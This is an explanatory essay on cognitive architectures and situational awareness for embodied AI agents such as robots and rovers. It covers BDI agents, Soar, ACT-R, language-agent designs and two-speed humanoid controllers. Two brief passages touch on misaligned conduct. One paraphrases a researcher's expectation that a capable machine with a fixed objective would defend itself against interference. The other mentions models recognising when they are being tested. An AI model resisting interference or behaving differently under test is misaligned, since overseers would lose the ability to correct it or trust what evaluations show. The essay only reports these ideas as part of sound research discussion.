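# Cognitive architectures for embodied AI agents with situational awareness and intent, and what they contribute to trustworthiness

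## Embodied agents and what it takes to trust them

An embodied agent is a system that senses and acts on its surroundings through a body, such as a robot or an aircraft. Engineers build some of these agents around an explicit design that holds a picture of the situation, goals and commitments. Such a design is called a *cognitive architecture*. It consists of the fixed memories and processing steps that turn an agent's knowledge into behaviour, whatever the task. For these agents, *situational awareness* means perceiving the surroundings, understanding what they mean for the task, and projecting what will happen next. *Intent* covers both what people have told the system to achieve and the plans the agent has committed to.

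If an agent acts on beliefs and intentions that people can read, people should be able to predict what it will do, and perhaps even prove that it will do the right thing. That would be a large safety advantage over a machine whose behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers. But this reasoning relies on several unstated assumptions, some much weaker than others.

### A rover among waste drums

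*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) uses the worked example of a wheeled rover in a store where steel drums hold low-level radioactive waste. The rover patrols a set of waypoints and takes a radiation reading at each one to check that the drums are sound. It keeps a given distance from the drums and avoids high-radiation areas if it can. Variants of this robot appear repeatedly in research on checking autonomous machines. The rover in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) must also visit its waypoints in a strict order, stay out of no-go zones and end the mission when its battery runs low.

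The rover works in a loop. Its sensors produce raw data, which a software module cleans up. The agent then interprets the result as logical statements it can reason about, such as "there is an obstacle between waypoint A and waypoint B". These are its *beliefs*. In this literature, a belief is a statement that the agent stores and acts on, whether or not it is true. The agent also has *goals*, which are states of affairs to bring about (such as having a reading from every waypoint), and a library of plans that engineers wrote beforehand for this mission. It picks a plan that suits its beliefs, and the goal or plan it has committed to is an *intention*. Lower-level software turns the intention into wheel commands, the rover moves, the sensors produce new data, and the loop starts over. Programmers call this a BDI agent, for beliefs, desires (an older word for goals) and intentions.

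Suppose the rover is driving from A to B and comes to believe that an obstacle blocks the way. The new belief triggers a different plan, so the rover gives up on B and heads for C. If an operator asks why, a separate explainer component can put together the answer from the agent's record, which contains the belief, the rule against collisions and the change of plan. An inspector can also ask a hypothetical question, such as why the rover can't go to waypoint X. The agent then does a dry run of the instruction, and the explainer reports that the map puts X too close to a drum. Luckcuck and colleagues proposed this design but left building it to future work.

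A simulated relative does exist. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2022), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, added a BDI agent to a simulated rover with 12 waypoints to inspect. They describe the robot as four parts. One estimates its position, one drives it, one sorts radiation readings into green (below 120), orange (120 up to 250) and red (250 and above), and the agent itself issues just two commands, "move" and "inspect". The agent's rules are short:

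- At a waypoint it has not inspected, it inspects.
- After an inspection with a green reading, it moves to the next waypoint.
- After an orange or red reading, or when no waypoints remain, it returns to the exit.

Anyone can predict what this agent will do by working through its three rules on paper. If it detects green at waypoint 6, it will set off for waypoint 7, and if it detects red, it will set off for the exit. This predictability is the appeal of readable agents. However, the rules leave out much of how the robot works. They assume that the rover's estimate of its position is correct, that "move" gets it to its destination, and that green means safe.

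### From embedded to embodied systems

In *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, Rueß (2022) looks beyond modest machines like the rover and argues that engineering must move from *embedded* systems to *embodied* ones. An embedded system is a computer built into a machine to do a fixed task in a known setting, like the autopilot that lands an aeroplane. It behaves deterministically and changes only when someone updates it, and a human can take over. The embodied systems he describes work in uncertain settings, behave in largely unpredictable ways, keep learning after deployment, and have less and less human control to fall back on.

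He gives them five characteristics. They are *cognitive*, in that they act on situational awareness, model-building and planning. They are *intent-driven*, in that they act on goals set by people and other machines. These goals are ideally stated as outcomes rather than methods, and can change while the system is running. They are *federated*, in that several of them coordinate on a joint task. They are *autonomous*, in that their own knowledge, beliefs and preferences increasingly determine what they do. They are *self-learning*, in that they improve through experience and exploration.

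His robotic copilot illustrates this. On a long flight with two pilots, one could sleep while the other flies with the machine's help. The copilot would handle the radio, interpret weather data and adjust the route, monitor the human pilot, and talk to the cabin crew in an evacuation. When something went wrong, it would look for an explanation and work out a response with the pilot, using a model of what the pilot believes. If smoke filled the cockpit, it might have to take over without an orderly handover. In the most extreme case, where damage has changed how the aircraft flies, it would relearn to fly it in flight.

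*Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) divides autonomy into five functions: perception, reflection (building and updating a model of the surroundings), goal management, planning, and self-adaptation. These functions give a useful scale for judging how autonomous the rover is. A thermostat needs none of them, because its goals never change, its controller only switches between two modes, and temperature readings need no interpretation. A driverless car is at the other end, because it faces traffic it cannot fully predict and rules that are hard to write down. The drum-store rover falls between the two. It perceives, keeps a map, chooses between carrying on and going home, and plans its route, but it does not adapt. In Rueß's terms, it is cognitive and somewhat autonomous, but it works alone and does not learn.

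The rover is therefore the easy case. If readable beliefs and intentions don't make the rover predictable, they are unlikely to do so for the copilot. Success with the rover is less likely to carry over to the copilot, because a method that relies on fixed rules no longer works once the agent starts rewriting its own skills during flight.

Rueß lists cognitive architectures among the open challenges. He names several, of which Soar is the best known, and observes that there is no agreement on what counts as one. He asks "if and how" their principles help in the design of embodied systems, but does not answer the question. The demonstrations he cites include robots that collect trash and soda cans, a robotic crane and an automated stamp distribution centre. These are evidence that a cognitive architecture can run a machine, but nothing in his report shows that anyone should trust that machine.

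### Trust and trustworthiness

*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) finds that philosophy and psychology both treat trust as one party's attitude towards another, and trustworthiness as a property of the party being trusted. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) connects the two by describing a system's trustworthiness as the properties that justify relying on it.

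People can trust a robot more or less than its trustworthiness warrants. An operator may trust a rover with a faulty radiation detector because nothing has gone wrong for a year, or distrust a sound rover after a single scare. A fluent answer to "why did you go to C?" from the explainer described above raises trust straight away, but it makes the robot more trustworthy only if the answer is accurate and somebody uses it to find and fix faults.

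Trustworthiness also depends on the job. A recent survey, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), ties every claim of trustworthiness to a particular configuration, set of tasks, environment, authority structure and body of evidence. "The rover is trustworthy" is therefore shorthand for something like "this rover, with this software, is fit to patrol this store under this supervision". If someone rearranges the drums in the store, the claim needs to be reviewed. After a series of workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) likewise concluded in *Assured Autonomy* that assurance depends on context and cannot be settled once and for all.

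To trust an ordinary machine, it might be enough to know what it does in response to its inputs. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls these behavioural properties and argues that AI agents need a further class, cognitive properties, which concern how the agent decides. The best argument for this is an example in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020). One car breaks the speed limit because it has a false belief about the limit, and another because it believes that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. Both commit the same offence, but the first car needs better information about speed limits, while the second raises the question of whether its rules should allow the exception. An investigator can look up which of the two happened if the agent's beliefs are on record, but has to guess or run experiments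 if the controller is opaque.

### The vocabulary of checking

*Predictability* means that someone can say in advance, within stated tolerances, what the rover will do in a given situation. It is a weaker property than safety, because a rover that always hits the third drum is predictable but unsafe.

*Verification* means showing that the rover meets a stated specification, by proof where possible. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) gave an inspection robot a separate BDI agent whose only duty is to stop the robot as soon as it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. They verified the agent by model checking, an automatic search through every possible run of a program for one that breaks the specification. The specification covers only obstacles the robot detects, so if the laser scanner misses a pillar, the agent can fail to stop and still meet it. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge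 this and exclude low-level sensor processing and the safety of the whole system from what they verify.

*Validation* means checking whether the specification was the right one and whether the finished robot does what people need. For example, the simulated rover's written requirements name only red as too high, but the agent's specification also sends the rover home on orange. Someone who knows the store has to decide whether an orange reading should end the patrol, because a proof that the agent meets its specification would not settle that.

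*Testing* means running the system, or a part of it, on chosen cases and looking at what happens. To check the simulated rover's navigation, Luckcuck and colleagues sent it to random spots in the store 47 times. It stopped 21.4 cm from its target on average, and 43 cm away in the worst run. They had set the navigation software to accept an error of 25 cm in each direction, and on that basis they count the component as meeting its specification, although the worst run exceeded the accepted error.

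*Certification* is an independent body's finding that a system complies with the regulations. Fisher and colleagues describe it as a legal assessment more than a scientific one. A drum store in Britain would fall under the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the civil nuclear regulator. According to Rueß, current certification regimes require engineers to specify and verify a system's behaviour and operating context in full before it enters service. A rover with fixed plans in a mapped room might meet that requirement, but Rueß's copilot could not, because part of its behaviour would develop only in flight.

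### The argument in four premises

With these terms in hand, the case for readable agents looks like this.

1. The agent's readable beliefs and intentions cause what it does.
2. Its beliefs match the world.
3. Its rules and goals stay as they were when people examined them.
4. Its goals are the right ones.

**Conclusion:** people can forecast what the agent will do, and can prove that it will behave correctly.

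Each premise supports a little more of the conclusion. If beliefs and intentions really do cause the behaviour, people can read them to learn what the rover will *try* to do. This premise holds more or less by construction in a BDI agent, since the program consults its beliefs, selects a plan and sends out the command. But it holds only down to a certain level of detail. The simulated rover's agent sends the command "move to waypoint 7", and a separate path planner picks the route between the drums. The premise fails for a machine that produces its action by one process and its stated reasons by another.

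What the rover tries to do will match what actually happens only if its beliefs are true. In the dry run for the inspector, the rover refuses to go to X because its map puts X too close to a drum. If a drum has moved, or the rover is 43 cm from where it believes it is, the same sound reasoning can take it somewhere it should never be. Checking the rover's logic would not reveal this problem, because the error is in its beliefs.

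Forecasts and proofs also describe the agent as it was when people examined it, and they will still hold next month only if its rules and goals have not changed since. The rover meets this condition because it never learns anything, although a software update would mean checking again. The self-learning systems that Rueß expects, however, are meant to change during operation.

Even when a proof shows that an agent meets its specification, the specification may be wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that a stable controller can faithfully carry out an unsafe objective. Rueß sees very little chance that people can state their objectives for a machine in the real world completely and correctly, and he expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to defend itself against interference. A cognitive architecture does not solve that problem, but it can put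 the goal in writing, which gives an inspector some chance of noticing that it is wrong before the rover sets off.

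## What a cognitive architecture is

The agent in the simulated drum store has three rules, and its cognitive architecture is the software that applies them. The architecture holds the latest radiation reading, finds the rule that fits it, chooses between rules when two fit at once, and sends the resulting command to the wheels. In *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, Laird (2022) defines a cognitive architecture as the task-independent infrastructure that learns, encodes and applies an agent's knowledge to produce behaviour.

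Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, and ACT-R are the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022), by one of Soar's creators, lists what the infrastructure contains: memory stores, formats for the data in them, processes that work on the data, and interfaces between the parts. An agent can learn new facts and rules, but learning cannot add a memory store or change how the stores connect.

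### Three neighbours

An architecture is separate from the knowledge loaded into it. For example, the rule "After a red reading, return to the exit" is knowledge. If engineers moved the same software to a robot that sorts parcels, they would discard that rule but keep the part of the architecture that compares rules with sensor data. People who build Soar agents write rules and load maps, but they never change the architecture's C and C++ code, and the agent can't access it either.

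In machine learning, "architecture" usually means how many layers a neural network has and how they connect. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, also stays the same from task to task, but it only specifies how numbers flow from one layer to the next. It has no designated place for the current goal or the robot's position. The network may well have learned something about both, but a person would have to run experiments to find where that information is stored.

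Developers also wrap software around a language model to assemble its input, run tools, keep records and restart the job after a failure. Whether this software amounts to a cognitive architecture depends on what it does with the information it stores. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, point out that "memory" can mean an event log in one product and a searchable store or a library of skills in another. They grade such mechanisms from 0, where only the name matches, to 4, where experience changes how the mechanism works. A stored record of an intention gets a 2 if nothing in the software automatically acts on it. To get a 3, it needs an explicit trigger that carries out the intended step.

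That distinction matters for the first premise of the argument for readable agents, that an agent's readable beliefs and intentions cause its actions. A developer can easily add a field called "intention" to any agent, but if no part of the program uses the field, nobody can predict the agent's actions by reading it.

### Soar's decision cycle

Soar has a short-term *working memory*, which holds what the agent currently perceives, its goals and its intermediate conclusions. Laird describes working memory as where the agent maintains its situational awareness. Soar also has three long-term memories, one for if-then rules, one for facts such as the robot's map, and one for snapshots of past situations.

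The agent acts by choosing *operators*. An operator is a thing the agent could do, such as turning left or looking up a fact. Soar chooses and carries out operators in a loop:

1. *Input.* Soar copies new sensor data, and any facts it has fetched from long-term memory, into working memory.
2. *Elaboration.* Rules draw conclusions from the data. In Laird's example, a rule marks an object as close enough to pick up if it is no more than 8 inches away, so that other rules can test for that label and ignore the distance.
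3. *Proposal and evaluation.* Some rules propose operators that suit the situation. Others compare the proposals, for example by stating that A is better than B or that the agent must reject C.
4. *Selection.* Once no more rules fire, a fixed procedure picks one operator on the basis of those preferences.
5. *Application.* The rules for the chosen operator change working memory, for instance by writing "drive forward" in the area reserved for motor commands.
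6. *Output.* Soar sends the commands to the motors, and the loop starts again.

All the rules that match fire together, so the order they are written in doesn't matter. Conclusions and proposals last only as long as the reasons for them. If a robot proposes driving forward because its path is clear, and then somebody steps in front of it, the proposal disappears without any rule having to cancel it.

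In Soar, changes made in the application phase persist until a rule removes them. A rover that notes "waypoint 6 inspected" will keep that note even if a worker later swaps the drum there. So Soar automatically keeps only some of an agent's beliefs in line with its sensors, and whoever writes the rules has to handle the others.

A robot needs to complete this loop in about 50 milliseconds to respond in real time. According to Laird, Soar does so even with millions of items in long-term memory, and developers have used it on more than 20 real robots.

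### Two cycles by hand

Four rules are enough for a small version of the drum-store patrol:

- Rule 1: If the waypoint last reached has a reading below 120, mark it green.
- Rule 2: If the waypoint last reached has no reading, propose *inspect*.
- Rule 3: If the waypoint last reached is green, propose *move* to each neighbouring waypoint that has no reading.
- Rule 4: If Soar has selected an operator, write the matching command for the detector or the wheels.

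Suppose the rover has just arrived at waypoint 6, waypoint 7 is the only neighbour without a reading, and the detector responds before the second cycle starts.

| Phase | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The rover is at waypoint 6, which has no reading. | A reading of 85 arrives for waypoint 6. |
| Elaboration | Rule 1 does not match. | Rule 1 marks waypoint 6 green. |
| Proposal | Rule 2 proposes *inspect*. | The proposal to inspect lapses, and rule 3 proposes *move to 7*. |
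| Selection | *Inspect* is the only candidate and wins. | *Move to 7* is the only candidate and wins. |
| Application | Rule 4 writes "take a reading". | Rule 4 writes "drive to waypoint 7". |
| Output | The command goes to the detector. | The command goes to the path planner. |

As with the three-rule agent, anyone who knows the rules and the contents of working memory can fill in this table in advance.

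### When the rules run out

Suppose waypoints 7 and 12 are both neighbours without a reading. Rule 3 fires twice and produces two proposals, and no rule prefers either. Soar registers an *impasse*, whereas many programs would pick one at random or stop. It then opens a *substate*, a separate workspace in which the agent runs the same decision cycle to work out how to choose between the proposals. There the rover might consult its map, find that 7 is nearer, and create the preference "7 is better than 12". This settles the tie, so Soar deletes the substate and the rover sets off for 7.

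A tie is one of three types of impasse. Another occurs when no rule proposes anything. This would happen if the reading at waypoint 6 were 300, because nobody wrote a rule for going home. Soar would open a substate, find no suitable rules there either, and open another below that, while the rover stayed beside the most radioactive drum in the store. The fault would be easy to diagnose because the stack of impasses records which kind of knowledge was missing.

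The third type occurs when the same operator stays selected from one cycle to the next. Sometimes the action simply takes time. If the detector needs two seconds, the rover waits through dozens of cycles. In other cases the operator is too abstract for any single rule to carry out. "Return to the exit" might be one of these, and in the substate the rover would break it down into planning a route, driving to the first corner, and so on. Laird gives the example of a cleaning robot whose *fetch* operator breaks down into remembering a location, finding the object, going to it, picking it up and coming back.

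Impasses make the agent more capable but harder to predict. To predict how the rover will settle a tie, a person needs to know everything it might consult in the substate. The extra reasoning also takes time, and a designer can let the agent settle for a worse or even random choice if it is running late. Two rovers with the same rules and beliefs could then make different choices because one had a slower processor.

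Soar also leaves it to the programmer to make working memory understandable. Apart from the areas that connect to other parts of the system, working memory has no predefined structure, even for goals. A programmer could write "g17: true" instead of "goal: inspect all waypoints" and get identical behaviour.

### ACT-R, LIDA and the Common Model

ACT-R came out of psychology, and its main purpose is to model how people think, including how long they take and what they forget. Its working memory is much smaller than Soar's, with a fixed set of buffers that each hold one item, so an ACT-R agent must repeatedly store intermediate results in long-term memory and retrieve them. ACT-R also fires one rule at a time, whereas Soar uses many rules to assemble each operator.

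Soar and ACT-R handle competing rules differently. Suppose the rover's battery is low and waypoint 6 is green, so one rule calls for going home and another for moving on. Without a preference between the two, Soar treats this as a tie and reaches an impasse. ACT-R compares the rules' *utilities*, numbers it adjusts based on past rewards, and fires the rule with the higher utility.

Laird describes a "wall" between an agent's data and what he calls metadata, such as the utility of a rule or how recently the agent used a fact. Soar has metadata too. The architecture uses metadata to decide what the agent remembers and does, but this information never appears in working memory. Engineers can still log it, but an explanation that cites only beliefs and goals ("the battery was low, so I went home") would leave out why the agent used that rule rather than another.

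LIDA treats choice as a competition for attention. Fan and Lan describe small specialised processes that form coalitions and compete for a limited workspace. LIDA then broadcasts the winning coalition's content to all the memory and action processes, and the results affect what enters the workspace next. In a LIDA rover, the low battery and the green reading would compete for the whole system's attention. Predicting the rover's behaviour therefore requires predicting what it will attend to before working out which rule applies.

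Despite such differences, the similarities between Soar, ACT-R and a third architecture, Sigma, led Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom to propose the *Common Model of Cognition*. They compare it to the Standard Model of particle physics in an article for The Conversation. The Common Model has a central working memory connected to modules for perception, movement, skills and long-term facts. Each cycle selects and carries out one internal action, and complex thought comes from long sequences of these cycles. The model has no special module for planning or language.

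The Common Model is an abstract specification, not software that can be installed on a robot. In *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025) want agents to reason about their own abilities and thought processes as well, using explicit descriptions of them in working memory. The central memory is the useful part for someone trying to check an agent, because if everything that drives immediate behaviour passes through it, they can inspect it all in one place.

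### Language models in place of rules

Someone has to write Soar's rules, or at least enough of them for the agent to learn the rest. After 40 years of work on the system, Laird marked it "no" for core and common-sense knowledge in his scorecard. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* that such architectures had lost popularity in AI because they work only in domains that logical statements can describe and need many rules written in advance. They thought that language models could help with both problems.

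An old example from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon is a thermostat made of if-then rules. One rule turns the furnace on if the temperature is below 70°F and the furnace is off. Another calls for repairs and switches on an electric heater if the temperature is below 32°F. Both rules match at 30°F with the furnace off, so the thermostat also needs a procedure for deciding which goes first, and cognitive architectures supply that procedure.

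A language model works similarly on text. It can extend a prompt X with any of a huge number of continuations Y, and each continuation amounts to the rule "if the text is X, extend it to XY". The model assigns each continuation a probability, P(Y | X), and samples one. It therefore behaves like a huge set of rules that nobody wrote, with probabilities in place of priorities. Sumers and colleagues concluded that the control procedures built for rule systems might also work for language models.

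"Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents" proposes a design with three parts. The agent has a working memory and long-term memories, as in Soar. Its actions are either internal, such as retrieving a fact or reasoning, or external, such as moving a robot. A decision loop alternates between planning and execution. A rover built this way might hold the text "at waypoint 6, reading 85, waypoint 7 not inspected" in working memory, and the language model would propose driving to waypoint 7.

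An inspector could read that text as easily as Soar's working memory, and probably more easily. But the step from the text to the proposal happens inside the model, so the inspector has no equivalent of the four rules to work through. Sumers and colleagues acknowledged that the opacity and randomness of language models make them hard to analyse and control. Forecasting such an agent's actions requires reading both its beliefs and the process that turns them into action, but only the beliefs are readable.

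Some designs keep the readable rules and use a language model to supply them. *CogRec* (2025) describes a Soar agent that makes recommendations. The agent consults a language model only when it reaches an impasse, then stores the answer as a new rule. In *NL2GenSym* (2025), language models write Soar rules from plain-language descriptions. An engineer can read the resulting rules before trusting them, but someone has to do this, and a plausible rule can still be wrong.

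Language agents have copied some parts of the older architectures more thoroughly than others. Fan and Lan compared ten historical designs with eight general software frameworks and 42 specialised systems. Adaptive memory and recovery from failure were common, but none of the systems combined lasting intentions with conditions for reconsidering them and the ability to change method midway, although some had parts of this. The results are provisional because no second person had yet coded the systems independently. If they hold up, the lack of this combination is one of five gaps between current agents and the older designs. The combination is central to BDI agents, and it makes an agent's stated plan a good guide to its next move.

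### Robots that run at two speeds

A large model that can reason about a scene runs too slowly to keep a humanoid robot balanced. In 2025 and 2026, several leading robot makers therefore split the work between a slow vision-language model that interprets the scene and selects actions, and a fast network that moves the body. Some of these companies call the two parts System 2 and System 1, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for deliberate and automatic thinking.

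The American company Figure added a third level, System 0, in January 2026. In *Introducing Helix 02*, System 2 interprets the scene and sequences the task, System 1 sets targets for every joint 200 times a second, and System 0 handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. Figure showed a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher without human help in a continuous four-minute run of 61 actions. System 0 is a neural network with 10 million parameters, trained on more than 1,000 hours of human movement, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The change improved the robot's movement, but inspectors now have to test the balance controller because they can no longer check it by reading its code.

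Google DeepMind offers the two levels as separate models. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) presented a reasoning model that plans a task and can carry it out by calling a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. In July 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) announced a later version with better video understanding, use of tools and coordination of several robots. This version can work out the next step while the robot is still performing the current one. Parada (2026) introduced the newest movement model on 10 November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calling it the company's most capable yet. In a Mercedes-Benz pilot, humanoid robots running it sorted car parts with a 96% success rate, according to kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель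 Gemini Robotics 2.5*.

The readability of these designs depends mostly on the message that passes between the slow part and the fast part. Google DeepMind's movement models accept instructions in language, so the planner can send a sentence that a person can log and compare with what the robot does next. In Helix 02, System 2 sends "semantic latents", lists of numbers that only System 1 can interpret. Figure paraphrases them with phrases such as "Carry the bowls to the counter", but the robot acts on the numbers. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 likewise pairs a vision-language model with a separate action network, and the connection between them is also learned. According to NVIDIA's notes on version N1.6, its engineers later changed that connection by removing a learned adapter and retraining the top layers of the vision-language model.

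A message such as "the task is 60 to 80% complete" is easy to read but can still be wrong. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports that the ER 2 planner was 57.4% accurate at identifying which fifth of a task a robot had reached. It did much better at detecting when an action should end, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds.

### Is a single network a cognitive architecture?

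Suppose a robot has no planner, only one vision-language-action model. The model takes camera images and the instruction "put the lid back on the drum" and outputs joint movements. This robot seems to have a cognitive architecture under Laird's short definition. Its layout is the same for every task, and it encodes knowledge in its weights and uses it to produce behaviour. Engineers can swap the weights and keep the layout, much as Soar's users swap rules.

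The longer definition requires distinct memories with known contents and processes that connect them, which rules out the single network. In Soar, an engineer can find where the current situation is stored, replace "waypoint 7: no reading" with a number, and know which rules will respond. In the single network, the instruction is separate and anyone can read or change it, but the robot's estimate of where the lid is and any commitment to finish the job are mixed together in the network's internal activity. A model that reacts only to the current image might have no lasting commitment.

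The longer definition is more useful, because under the short one almost any trained robot has a cognitive architecture and the term becomes uninformative. Under the longer definition, a vision-language-action model is a component that an architecture can contain, as in the Gemini robots. Two-speed designs fall between a component and a full architecture. Helix 02 has fixed stages with clear functions and keeps track of its task for minutes at a time, but Figure describes no separate memory where a person could look up what the robot believes.

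This also means that an agent can have an architecture without being readable. Soar makes readability easy, while Helix 02 has a good deal of structure but is not very readable. An architecture alone is therefore not enough to support the argument for readable agents.

### Do robots need a central picture at all?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in the 1980s and 1990s that robots do better without a complete internal model of their surroundings. A robot that has to build such a model and plan with it before moving will be slow, and the world may have changed by the time it acts. Mistakes in the model also spread to everything that depends on it. Brooks preferred to connect sensors to motors through layers of simple behaviours. The lowest layer makes the robot avoid obstacles, the next makes it wander, and a higher one makes it explore. Each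 layer works directly from what the sensors detect, so the robot uses the world itself, which is always up to date, in place of a stored model.

If Brooks was right, the central memory that makes an agent easy to inspect also makes it a worse robot. His argument is strong where speed matters, such as when a rover is 5 cm from a pillar and has no time to deliberate.

But the drum store also shows where purely reactive behaviour fails. The rover cannot sense from waypoint 9 whether it has inspected waypoint 4, so it needs a record. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, describes this as a general weakness of reactive designs, because the same observation can call for different actions depending on facts the agent cannot currently observe. Designs that plan from a model can instead follow outdated plans or miss deadlines while planning. He considers hybrids the most practical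 choice, with fast reactive layers near the motors and slower reasoning above them.

The two-speed robots follow this pattern, and their design is consistent with much of Brooks's argument. In Helix 02, the parts that keep the robot upright and control its grip run far faster than the part that understands language. Reading every belief in the top layer would show what the robot is trying to do, but not whether it will crush the glass. Layering also creates new ways to fail. Nowaczyk says hybrids usually break down through poor coordination, for example when it is unclear which layer has authority. The rover's reasoning layer may direct it to continue to waypoint 7 while its reactive layer stops it from passing a drum. Unless someone has decided which layer takes priority and when to give up, the rover could stay there until its battery runs down.

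### The same architecture runs good and bad programs

All Soar agents run on the same code. A rover with the rule "if there is a drum ahead, drive forward" would go through the same steps of input, elaboration, proposal, selection, application and output as a careful one. In this respect an architecture is like a Python interpreter, which runs whatever program it is given, so the fact that a rover runs on Soar is not evidence that it is safe.

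This objection is correct but incomplete, because the program isn't enough by itself either. When the battery is low and the reading is green, the rules "go home" and "move on" both apply. Soar reaches an impasse, ACT-R picks the rule with the higher utility, and a simple priority list picks whichever rule comes first. The same two rules can therefore send the rover to the exit or deeper into the store, depending on what runs them.

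An architecture can also limit the harm a bad program does. In Soar, a substate has no direct connection to the motors, so its commands have to go through the top level, where other rules can monitor them. An engineer still has to write those rules. Nowaczyk goes further and claims that reliability is chiefly a property of the architecture. His example is an agent that looks after a fleet of electric vehicles. A generative model proposes what to do about an overheating battery, and separate components check the proposal against fixed limits, simulate it, and halt if anything looks wrong. These components can stop a bad proposal before it reaches the vehicle.

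He supports the claim with this worked example rather than measured failure rates, and the example depends on somebody having set the right limits. If the permitted battery temperature is too high, the battery will overheat even though every component works as designed. A proof about the drum-store rover depends on the same two things, the engineers' rules, including any limits they set, and how the architecture chooses when the battery is low and the reading is green.

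## Situational awareness of the world, of oneself and of being tested

A rule such as "if a person is in the way, stop" helps only if the rover's memory is updated in time to show that a person is in the way. Situational awareness provides that information. The term comes from the study of human operators. In 1995 Mica Endsley divided situational awareness into perception, comprehension and projection, as Hildebrandt recounts in *Governing the Transition to Action* (2026).

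AI safety researchers also use "situational awareness" to mean a model's knowledge that it is an AI model and that somebody may be testing it. A machine can have this ability without being aware of its physical surroundings, and vice versa. For example, a chatbot that reliably detects tests may have no sensors, while a rover that tracks every worker in the store may have no representation of a test.

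### A worker steps backwards

Suppose the rover is driving along an aisle at 0.5 metres per second. A worker stands 1.5 metres ahead of it and 0.9 metres to the left of its route, reading the label on a drum. He starts walking backwards towards the route at 0.3 metres per second without looking round.

At the level of perception, the rover has to detect that something is there and moving. Its laser scanner returns a list of distances several times a second. Software groups neighbouring distances into objects and matches the objects from one scan to the next, which also gives their speed. The result is a list of *tracks*, each with a position, a velocity and a margin of error. Perception fails if the worker has no track because a drum hides him, or if his track is in the wrong place or out of date.

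Comprehension connects the track to the rover's other records. The rules need statements such as "object 31 is a person" and "object 31 is moving towards the route". Image-recognition software can label the object, and if-then rules like those in Soar's elaboration phase can derive the rest. Even when the position is right, comprehension fails if the object is misinterpreted. The software might label the worker as a drum on a trolley, or as a person who has seen the rover and will wait.

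When the worker takes his first step, the route is still clear, so a rover without projection will not brake until he is in front of it. A rover with projection extends each track forward in time and compares the result with its own planned path. In 3 seconds, the rover will cover 1.5 metres and the worker will cover 0.9 metres, so they will meet. The output is a list of predicted positions and times, ideally covering several possible paths per object with a probability for each, because the worker may stop or turn. Projection fails if the worker's actual path is not among the predictions, or if the warning comes too late for the rover to stop.

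An agent keeps all this in a data structure called the *situation model*. In Soar it is part of working memory. *Goal-driven Situation Awareness Process Based on Predictive Modeling* (Burov) represents it as a knowledge graph, where nodes stand for things such as the worker and the aisle, and links stand for relations such as "is walking towards". The agent selects the part of the graph relevant to the current context, so the rover can ignore drums two aisles away.

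Burov also describes a five-level scheme that he considers the most widely accepted for machines: signals, entities, situations, impact and performance. It splits perception into signals and entities, which separates a faulty distance reading from a mistake about which object the readings belong to. The impact level covers planning as well as prediction. At the performance level, which has no counterpart among Endsley's levels, the system compares the situation with its goals and corrects its own models. Burov himself prefers a design that predicts first and uses the sensors to correct the prediction.

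Separate levels make accidents easier to investigate. If the rover hits the worker and the log has no track for him, engineers should look at the scanner. If the log has "object 31: drum", they should look at the image recognition. If it has "object 31: person, will pass at 1.2 metres", they should look at the prediction.

The vision-language models that now serve as robots' planners seem to be weak at projection. *ENACT* (2025) tested such models with 8,972 questions about household activities in a robot simulator. The models were better at inferring which actions had produced a series of views than at predicting the results of a series of actions. They did worse as the series grew longer, and they trailed humans. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

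### Ten requirements from air traffic control

Hildebrandt, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, turned Endsley's levels and later work on human-machine teams into ten requirements for what he calls *artificial situation awareness*. The requirements are meant for AI that advises people in safety-critical jobs, and his example is air traffic control. He compared three designs: a language model on its own, a language model that retrieves documents, and a team of specialised agents that share a knowledge graph. Some of those agents are language models, while others are ordinary programs that, for example, calculate the distance between two aircraft.

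He rates the team of agents as able to support all ten requirements in principle. The simpler designs do much worse:

| Requirement | What the system must do | Language model alone | With document retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time perception | Take in live data continuously | Not supported | Not supported |
| Structured comprehension | Combine the data into one picture | Minimal | Partial |
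| Projection | Model future states and when they will occur | Minimal | Not supported |
| Temporal depth | Keep a history, from seconds to weeks | Not supported | Partial |
| Transparency | Let operators inspect its internal state | Not supported | Partial |
| Operator state modelling | Estimate each operator's workload, attention and trust | Not supported | Not supported |
| Auditability | Record every step from data to output | Not supported | Partial |
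| Governed activation | Follow explicit rules on when to inform, recommend or act | Not supported | Not supported |
| Inter-agent coherence | Detect and resolve conflicting assessments | Not supported | Not supported |
| Self-monitoring | Judge how reliable its own processing is | Not supported | Not supported |

In his example, a projection agent detects that two aircraft are converging and puts them on a watchlist. One pilot then turns left to avoid bad weather. A second agent looks up the required separation of 5 nautical miles and finds that controllers solved similar cases by having an aircraft descend. With four to five minutes left, a component called the activation governor chooses the response "recommend with urgency", and the human controller decides. The system can read operational data but never sends a command to an aircraft.

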